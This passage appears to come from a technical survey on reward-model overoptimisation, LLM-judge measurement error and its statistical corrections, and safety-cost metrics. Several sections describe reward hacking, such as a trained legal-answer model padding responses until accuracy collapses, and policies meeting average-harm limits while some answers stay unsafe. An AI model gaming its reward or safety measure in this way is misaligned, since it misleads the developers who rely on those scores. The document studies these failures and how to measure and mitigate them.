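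Suppose quality is still standard normal, but the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1. A score above 10 can then come from an error of about 10, which has a chance of one in 1,000, or from a quality of about 10, which has a chance below one in 10²³. Nearly every answer that scores above 10 therefore has ordinary quality and a large error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of answers above a score threshold falls back to the average of all answers as the threshold rises.

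A KL penalty does not prevent this. In this example, an answer has a one-in-a-trillion chance of an error above 10,000. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats from its starting point. The divergence for best-of-2 sampling is almost ten times as large. Training may not find such a policy, and capping the scores rules out the unlimited gains that make it attractive. But capping also causes errors if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as it is for an agent that trades shares.

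Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

One study looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter chat model were roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were also roughly normal for the smaller reward model, but ambiguous for the larger one. The study then searched for token strings with extreme scores. Using the best string 1% of the time would give a policy a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original and raise its average score by less than 0.03 points. This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings.

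Even if a reward model's errors have light tails, stronger selection may not keep raising quality when the size of the errors depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal, and the reward model scores answers exactly unless they are within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds normal noise with a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But very high scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle, because large errors are more common there than excellent answers are elsewhere. As selection gets stronger, average quality should approach 1, not the 0 that Kwa and colleagues give, because answers at the top edge of the noisy band need the smallest error to reach a given high score. With either value, the gain stops growing, even though the reward model scores excellent answers exactly.

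### Measuring the decline

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of overoptimisation. Asking people to judge enough optimised answers would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the reference. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a language model against each one. This let them compare the smaller model's score with the reference score at every degree of optimisation.

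Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two curves fitted the gain in reference score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. α sets the early gain, and β sets the later loss. Under best-of-n, the reference score peaks at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws, and the gain is gone at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 draws, then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still predicted the scores well.

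Larger reward models did better under both methods. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, while β fell steadily as size increased, so a larger reward model mainly made the decline in the reference score later and slower. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher reference score, but the two policies' reference scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

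Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL limit doesn't suit both methods. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared reference scores at equal reward-model scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak reference score.

In the Gaussian example, quality always rises with the score, so it cannot produce these curves. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in early gains to noise like that in the example, and the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimisation can then make answers longer than is helpful.

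Training can take such a preference much further than selection because it changes the policy. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a handwritten score for citations, legal jargon and length. The score rose while accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Answers grew until they filled the 256-token limit, which usually cut off the final line, where the verdict belonged. The score was not learned from preferences, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often learned reward models fail this badly.

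Gao and colleagues used a reward model as the reference in their experiments, with the same architecture as the models they tested. The reference may therefore make errors similar to those of the tested models, and the curves do not show errors they share. The curves also do not show any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and they warn against extrapolating to stronger policies.

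### Separate limits on data and divergence

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, possible answers have independent normal rewards with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random share p of them relevant. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in true reward satisfies

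$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The budget K matters because moving the average of a normal distribution by δ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least δ²/2 nats. The amount of data also matters, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The developer knows nothing about other answers to that prompt, and the best of N independent normal draws is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average.

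If p is 1%, 10,000 comparisons limit the gain to 3.26σ, and a KL budget above 5.3 nats cannot raise that limit. A million comparisons, a hundred times as many, raise it by 37%, to 4.45σ. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and reward models that come within a constant factor of the bound, with noiseless labels or with Bradley-Terry noise.

The bound limits how high the average true reward can go, but it does not predict that further optimisation will lower it. In the paper's construction, each score is the expected true reward given all the comparisons, and optimising such a score further never reduces the average true reward. A decline can therefore occur only if the reward model uses its data imperfectly, as real ones do.

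Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from a different model family. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. The researchers drew up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average reference score reached at any number of answers.

For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, since a curve in log M explained 99.0% and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range, although statistical tests favoured √(log M) for both larger models when the labels were noiseless. Under either curve, returns to more preference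 data diminish sharply.

Two features of the design make the results look better than they would in practice. The researchers located each peak using the reference scores, which a developer would not have. They also simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting the 8,192 sampled answers instead of training a policy, so the simulation could not produce any answer the starting model had not already written. They name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

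### When more draws must make answers worse

As n grows, best-of-n picks answers from a narrower band at the top of the score range, and their average quality approaches that of the top-scoring answers. If those answers are worse on average than the ones chosen at some smaller n, quality has to fall at some point as n increases, however accurate the reward model is overall.

Khalaf and colleagues claim more: as n increases, average quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This gives four possible patterns, which are steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and steady decline. They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Let quality be 1 for answers between the 50th and 99th percentiles of score and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. Average quality under best-of-n is then

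$$0.99^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.9999^n.$$

This is 0.92 for 7 draws, 0.06 for 500 and 0.99 for 50,000, so quality turns twice.

The claim holds for best-of-n if quality first rises with the score percentile and then falls. This pattern is plausible for a reward model that overvalues length or confidence. In that case, a developer who labels selected answers at several values of n can stop trying larger values once quality has clearly started to fall, because it will not recover.

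### Remedies

**Early stopping** is the simplest response when the reference score peaks once and then falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping sooner. The penalty did not improve the reference score at a given KL divergence, though they suspect this result depends on their training settings.

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and true scores to find the best stopping point. They apply it to n and to the temperature of soft best-of-n, which picks an answer at random with probability proportional to e^{λr} instead of always taking the top one. A third method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of answers and comes within 0.007 nats of the optimal trade-off between score and KL divergence when scores are uniformly distributed. It also needs tuning against true scores,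 because being close to optimal for the reward model's score does not protect against the reward model's errors.

Softer selection has had limited success on robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests it on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. The researchers tried four degrees of softness on 60 cases, with 75 candidate actions. They call the improvement modest, and no single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of scoring error.

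**Ensembles** average the scores of several reward models. If four models have independent errors of the size in the Gaussian example, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the real gain from best-of-16 from 1.25 to 1.58. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gain rises only to 1.39, and adding more models could not raise it above 1.44. Reward models trained on the same preferences are likely to share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, state in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

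**Penalising unfamiliar answers** is meant to reduce errors outside the training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network predicts less accurately for unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score. The paper tests this with a 3-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and two other benchmarks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of draws, then the accuracy at 512 draws.

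| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

The first row is direct evidence of overoptimisation because it measures performance against correct answers rather than a synthetic scorer. The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, where the researchers had trained the small network, and less of it on the other two datasets. But choosing the most ordinary answer, without using the reward model's scores, did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two. The improvement may therefore come largely from ignoring a poor reward model. Repeating the experiment with a stronger reward model would better test whether the penalty preserves useful information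 in the scores.

**Fresh labels** on optimised answers address the cause, because they show the reward model outputs it overrates. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If developers split training into k rounds and train a new reward model before each, the final reference score rises by β·d·log k, so going from one round to four helps as much as going from four to sixteen. They assume, but did not test, that each new reward model starts with the same coefficients. Retraining also does not reduce the ordinary noise included in α.

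*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee for a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward function. Under the conditions of the paper's theorem, the best policy for the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy, though it may still earn much less than the best available policy.

The data ceiling derived by Aouad and colleagues does not directly apply to fresh labels either, because their theorem assumes that no one uses information about the rewards to choose which answers to compare. Labeling the current policy's best-scoring answers does use that information, and each comparison could be more useful as a result. The source of the labels also matters. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often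 end up with the same blind spots. Retraining on labels from an LLM judge that has the same weaknesses as the reward model will leave those weaknesses in place.

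## Averages, rates and differences between models

Developers also use reward models and LLM judges to measure a model, without selecting answers or training on the scores. This avoids the winner's curse, and errors that are independent across answers largely cancel in an average. If these errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in an average over 10,000 answers has a standard deviation of 0.01 points.

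Scoring more answers makes an average score more precise, but it doesn't remove errors that consistently go in one direction, such as a bonus for a policy's style.

### How false alarms inflate a low rate

Suppose an LLM judge checks a chatbot's answers for invented citations, and let θ be the true share of answers that contain one. The judge flags some of these answers correctly and some of the others by mistake. The share that it flags in total, the apparent rate, is

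$$p = \theta\cdot\text{sens} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{spec}),$$

where sens and spec are the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and 2% of answers contain an invented citation. Of 10,000 answers, 200 contain one, and the judge flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the other 9,800. The apparent rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, even though the judge classifies 94.9% of answers correctly. A judge that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly.

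If a new version of the chatbot halves the true rate to 1%, the judge flags 90 answers correctly and 495 by mistake, so the apparent rate falls only to 5.85%. The developer sees a 13% reduction instead of 50%. Even if the chatbot stopped inventing citations, the apparent rate would still be 5%.

The direction of the error depends on the true rate. If a third of the answers contain invented citations, the judge's misses and false alarms balance and the apparent rate is correct. If 60% do, the apparent rate is only 56%.

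### Correcting for known error rates

Solving the formula for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}.$$

The numerator subtracts the rate of false alarms that the judge would raise if there were no true cases, which leaves 6.7% − 5% = 1.7%. Dividing by the denominator, 0.85, gives the true rate of 2%. The denominator is known as Youden's index, and it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are unrelated to the truth.

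*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for LLM judges. It is unbiased if the developer knows both error rates exactly, but in practice the developer has to estimate them from human-labelled answers. In the example, a specificity estimate of 0.96, one point too high, raises the corrected rate from 2% to 3.1%, while an estimate of 0.93, two points too low, gives an impossible rate of −0.4%.

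At a true rate of 2%, a small error in the specificity changes the estimate 49 times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity, because there are 49 answers without an invented citation for every answer with one. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) derive the same ratio for a related method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*.

The correction assumes the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled answers as on the answers being measured. The share of true cases can differ between the two sets, so a developer can reuse labels from an older model or collect extra examples of a rare failure.

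### Correcting for the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the answers, and the developer measures how far the judge's average exceeds theirs on that sample. Subtracting this excess from the judge's average on the remaining answers gives

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat z_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat z_j - z_j).$$

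Here ẑ is the judge's label, z is the human label, n is the number of answers that only the judge labelled, and m is the number that both labelled.

Suppose the judge flags 6.7% of 10,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 500, it flags 33 and people flag 11. The judge flags 22 more than people do, or 4.4 percentage points, and subtracting this from 6.7% gives an estimate of 2.3%.

PPI works for any pattern of errors, and for numerical scores as well as yes-or-no labels. But the labelled answers must be a random sample of the answers being measured, so a new model usually needs new labels.

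A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge's labels count:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat z_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat z_j\right).$$

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the average of the human labels alone. The developer picks the λ that minimises the variance. In the example, this λ is about 0.25, because only 27% of the answers that the judge flags contain an invented citation, so each flag is weak evidence about the true rate.

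### How many labels each correction needs

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the methods and derive their variances. With ρ as the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels, the large-sample variances are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Rogan-Gladen:}\quad & \frac{1}{(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)\,\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})+\theta\,\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m}\right]\\[4pt]
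\text{PPI:}\quad & \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat z - z)}{m}\\[4pt]
\text{PPI++:}\quad & \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}\left(1-\frac{n}{n+m}\,\rho^2\right)
\end{aligned}$$

The estimate from human labels alone has a variance of θ(1−θ)/m. The table gives the number of human labels each method needs for a given 95% margin of error, if the judge can label unlimited answers. In the first case, the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80. The second case is the invented-citation example.

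| Method | True rate 50%, margin of 5 points | True rate 2%, margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 384 | 753 |
| PPI++ | 246 | 582 |
| PPI | 307 | 1,874 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 683 | 2,571 |

In the second case, a developer needs more labels with ordinary PPI or Rogan-Gladen than without the judge. The judge's 490 false alarms per 10,000 answers add more noise than its correct flags remove. With labels from the same model, Rogan-Gladen is more precise than human labels alone only if ρ is above about 0.71. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect.

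In large samples, PPI++ is never less precise than using human labels alone, but it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. This limit is 23% in the citation example and would be 81% for a judge with a correlation of 0.9.

Chen and colleagues also simulated datasets of 2,000 answers with 20, 100 or 200 human labels. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. With 20 labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimates were noticeably biased.

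They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They tested two LLM judges on three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. In each of 1,000 random splits, they treated 10% of the votes as labelled and estimated the win rate over all the votes. For some combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should. They were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen.

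The judges may have contributed almost nothing in this test. The 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval at most about 0.26 wide by the usual formula. If people had preferred each model equally often, the best judge's flags would have had a squared correlation of only about 0.22 with the human votes.

Shen and colleagues reduce the error further by limiting the judge's estimated error rates to a range that is plausible given the labelled data. On two real datasets, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. Estimating the error rates separately for answers on which the judge was more or less confident lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce. If the limits exclude the true error rates, the estimate is biased no matter how many answers the judge labels.

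PPI++ is therefore the better default for a single model with its own random sample of labels. Rogan-Gladen is competitive when a developer already has thousands of labels from earlier models and evidence that the judge makes the same errors on the new model.

### When a judge flags nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated quality check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the check caught two of them. Across several batches combined, it caught about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, although reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

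When the apparent rate is zero, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is specificity − 1, which is never positive, so the formula gives a true rate of zero or less whatever the sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without independent human labels, a rate of zero from such a check doesn't even put an upper limit on the true rate.

That conclusion holds only if the check's sensitivity is unknown. If the check were known to catch 20% of faulty conversations, finding none in 100 would put the true rate below about 15%, with 95% confidence. But if the 23 defects were in 23 different conversations, a check with that sensitivity would have only about a 1% chance of flagging none of them. The actual check was probably much less sensitive to these defects.

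An LLM judge scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, but the check ignored those scores. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected fault in 125, but none of these notes caused a failure. The check's sensitivity to these faults was therefore effectively zero, and a check with zero sensitivity and no false alarms reports a fault rate of zero, whatever the true rate.

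When the apparent rate is above zero, low sensitivity still makes the correction large and uncertain. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with an apparent rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 0.2, the true rate is 50% if the specificity is 1, but 33% if it is 0.95. They didn't measure the specificity, and their sensitivity figure is based on recurring problems instead of individual conversations, so these results only illustrate how large the undercount could be.

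PPI avoids this failure because it doesn't divide by an estimate of the judge's quality. If the judge flags nothing, the PPI estimate is the share of the labelled sample that people flagged.

### Comparing two models

Judges' errors can cancel when a developer compares two models. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both, subtracting one apparent rate from the other removes the false-alarm floor:

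$$p_A - p_B = (\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)(\theta_A-\theta_B).$$

The measured difference then has the right sign but is too small by a fixed factor, as long as the judge is better than chance. This is why a true fall of 1 point appeared as 0.85 points in the citation example.

The errors no longer cancel if the judge's error rates differ between the models. Suppose the new chatbot cuts the true rate of invented citations from 2% to 1% but writes longer reference lists, which lowers the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.93. The apparent rate then rises from 6.7% to 7.8%.

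*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a case where a judge reversed the order of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. The judge saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct solutions and only 75% of Gemma's.

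Correcting both models with the error rates measured on Qwen worsened the estimate to −33 points, because it divides an already wrong difference by a Youden's index of only 0.38. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model gave +14 points, with an interval of 9 to 20 points. The sign is right, but the estimate is too large and the interval excludes the true difference. One unlucky split between labelled and unlabelled questions could explain this.

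Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index for each model and the difference between the two values. A small difference doesn't guarantee that it is safe to use the same error rates for both models. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in Youden's index included zero, yet the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead.

A judge can also estimate the difference between two models accurately by luck. In law, Mistral Large overrated both models by nearly the same amount, so the raw difference was 2.5 points, close to the true difference of 2.6. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones in law but estimated the difference as −4.0 points.

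A comparison between two models is more precise when both answer the same questions. Subtracting their averages then removes much of the variation from questions that are hard for both models, and it also cancels prompt offsets.

### The reliability of a gain

Developers sometimes ask a language model to revise its own answer, then they score the revision by its gain over the draft. Individual gains can be far less reliable than the scores they are computed from. In classical test theory, a score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences in quality rather than error.

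Suppose draft scores and revision scores have the same variance σ² across prompts. Let their reliabilities be a and b, and let c be the correlation between the two scores. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the whole covariance cσ² comes from real quality. The variance of the true gains is then aσ² + bσ² − 2cσ², and the variance of the measured gains is 2σ² − 2cσ². Dividing the first by the second gives the reliability of the gain:

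$$\text{reliability} = \frac{(a+b)/2 - c}{1-c}.$$

If the scores of a draft and its revision each have a reliability of 0.9 and have a correlation of 0.8, the reliability of the gain is (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5. It is lower because subtracting the draft's score removes most of the quality that the two texts share but none of their independent errors. With a correlation of 0.85, only a third of the variance in measured gains comes from real gains.

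When a developer picks out the drafts whose revisions seem to have helped most, the winner's curse applies to the gains. Suppose the average gain is 0.4 points and one revision has a measured gain of 2.4. If the gains have a reliability of 0.5 and the scores are normally distributed, that revision's expected true gain is 1.4, because half of its 2-point lead over the average is likely to be error.

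The average gain over thousands of revisions can still be accurate, since independent errors cancel. The draft's score doesn't affect comparisons between revisions of the same draft, because it shifts all their gains equally, as a prompt offset would.

If the draft's and revision's scores share some of their errors, the gain is more reliable than the formula gives. In the example, error makes up 10% of the variance of each score. If half of that error is common to both texts, perhaps because the reward model scores an unusual topic too high, that half cancels in the subtraction and the reliability of the gain rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If all of the error is common, it cancels completely and the gains are exact.

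A bias that affects only the revision doesn't cancel. For example, revisions are often longer than drafts, so a reward model that favours length will give them higher scores on average even if they are no better.

### Severe and lenient judges

Some judges give consistently lower scores than others. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human scores and the most severe scored 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. Yet all 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who chose a judge by correlation would not have noticed the difference in severity.

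A judge's severity matters most when a score has to reach a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Sunkavalli shifted this judge's scores to match the human average on 100 labelled essays. That cut wrongful fails to 10% of essays, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed. Across all the judges, the shift reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, and using 30 labelled essays worked nearly as well as using 100. The remaining error comes from disagreement about particular essays, which a shift cannot remove. Scoring each essay several times made the scores more consistent but did not correct the judge's bias.

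Sunkavalli also tested whether severity distorts the ranking of judges by their agreement with human scores. Removing each judge's severity reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but chance could explain each reversal. The test could detect only large reversals, so it doesn't rule out smaller ones. It also didn't examine whether judges rank essays or language models correctly.

If a single judge takes the same number of points off every answer, its ranking of answers and the differences it finds between models stay the same. But a judge's severity can vary with quality. On two of four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher on better essays, which would make the gap between a good model and a very good one look smaller than it is. On another set, they were harsher on worse essays.

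Differences in severity distort a comparison between two models if different judges score them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who scored last year's model with the older judge and this year's with the newer one could mistake the newer judge's severity for a decline in quality.

Sunkavalli studied five version changes. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of them, each with a probability of at least 86%. The smallest change, a shift of 19 points, required about 100 essays. Calibrating each version of Sonnet on 100 human-scored essays removed the false decline on average, but left an error with a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

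### Predicting a model's average score

Routing means choosing which of several language models will answer a prompt before any of them responds. It can save money by sending easy prompts to cheaper models. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) predict the average reward-model score each language model would get on the prompt and base the choice on those predictions.

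They collected 4,000 prompts in four categories and drew 32 answers to each prompt from each of five open models. For each model, they then trained a linear predictor on half of the prompts. It estimated the average score of the model's 32 answers from the prompt's embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the prompt's content.

On the other half of the prompts, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variation in average scores from one reward model, and 22% to 45% for two others. They were much weaker within some categories. For one reward model, the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B's scores on mathematics prompts were less accurate than always guessing the category average.

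Part of this success may come from predicting prompt offsets rather than the quality of the models' answers. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest that reward models may still learn a common scale, because their training data contain many prompts with few answers each.

The offsets don't affect routing, because the router compares the models on the same prompt. It picks the model with the highest predicted score after subtracting a penalty for cost. At a given cost, this method scored higher than sending every prompt to the same model. With two of the three reward models, it also beat a router that was given each prompt's category and picked the best model for that category.

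These results measure success with the same reward model whose scores the router is designed to maximise. If the reward model scores one language model higher for its style, the router will send that model more prompts and the evaluation will count this as an improvement. The researchers also tested the method on multiple-choice questions with known answers, where it did nearly as well as choosing the best model for each subject. That supports the routing method, but the test used no reward model, so it provides little evidence about whether learned scores identify the better model.

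Routing by average score can also favour a model that is usually worse. A model that scores 20 on a tenth of its answers and 0 on the rest averages 2. The router would prefer it to a model that always scores 1.5, even though the first model gives the worse answer 90% of the time. Hasanaliyev and colleagues prove that the model with the higher average wins most comparisons if the gap between the averages is large relative to the spread of each model's scores. A developer can check this spread by scoring sampled answers, without human labels.

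## Safety measures computed from harm scores

Safety teams compute averages and rates from harm scores, which estimate how harmful an answer is or how likely it is to be harmful. Errors in these measures are hard to notice because serious harm is usually rare, and a single dangerous answer can matter more than thousands of harmless ones.

### Average safety cost

Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains two models on human comparisons. A reward model scores how helpful an answer is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. Developers then look for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost stays within a limit d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes this as

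$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d.$$

Comparisons alone would leave the level of the costs open, so labellers also mark each answer as safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the loss for a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful answer:

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_1)-c(x,y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1\,c(x,y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2\,c(x,y_2)\big).$$

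Here s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms push the harm scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, which makes zero a natural limit.

Ideally, every possible answer would have a harm score below zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to achieve with neural networks, so researchers limit the average harm score instead.

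Suppose a model answers ten prompts, and nine safe answers get a harm score of −1 each while one unsafe answer gets +5. The average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero even though 10% of the answers are unsafe. With these two scores, the average meets the limit as long as no more than one answer in six is unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation".

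A policy trained to keep its average harm score below a limit can meet that limit by making harmless answers even more cautious. If nine safe answers each score −1 and one unsafe answer scores +5, lowering each safe answer's score to −2 reduces the average as much as lowering the unsafe answer's score to −4.

Other summaries of the same ten scores give different results. The average of the positive part of each cost, max(c, 0), is 0.5. It is zero only if no answer has a positive cost, but it is the same for five answers at +1 as for one at +5. A developer could also read each cost as the log odds that a labeller would call the answer unsafe. A cost of −1 then means a 27% chance and a cost of +5 means a 99% chance, so labellers would call about 34% of the answers unsafe. That figure is right only if the costs are calibrated, and the comparison term in the loss can disturb their calibration.

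*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit. It proposes a method that gives a probabilistic guarantee, but a model with scores like those in the example could still pass, because their average is below zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Such a condition usually requires that, at every cost level, the share of the policy's answers above that level be no larger than the share in a reference distribution. This could rule out the answer at +5 if the cost model scores it as harmful.

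Researchers also use a cost model's average score to track safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 harmless examples, and its average safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. The paper describes higher cost-model scores as safer in one appendix and lower scores as safer in another, so anyone who reuses the measure has to check the sign first.

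They also tested whether the harm score a cost model gives a training example predicts how much safety a model loses by training on it. They ranked one dataset by harm score and trained a separate model on each of five groups of 1,000 examples. From the most harmful group to the least, the models' safety scores were −3.44, 0.59, 1.95, 1.52 and 3.65. The ranking correctly placed the most and least damaging groups but reversed the third and fourth. Because the same cost model also measured the models' safety, its errors could have affected both the ranking and the safety scores.

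### Attack success rates

An attack is a prompt meant to obtain a harmful answer, and an attack success rate is the share of attacks that a classifier or LLM judge labels successful. Like any apparent rate, it depends on the judge's false alarms and misses. Attacks also change the kind of answer a model gives, so the judge's error rates can differ between attacks.

*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. For each harmful request, the benchmark has four harmful answers and eight harmless ones, which include refusals, off-topic answers and empty agreement such as "Happy to help". A judge gets full credit for a request only if it scores all four harmful answers above all eight harmless ones.

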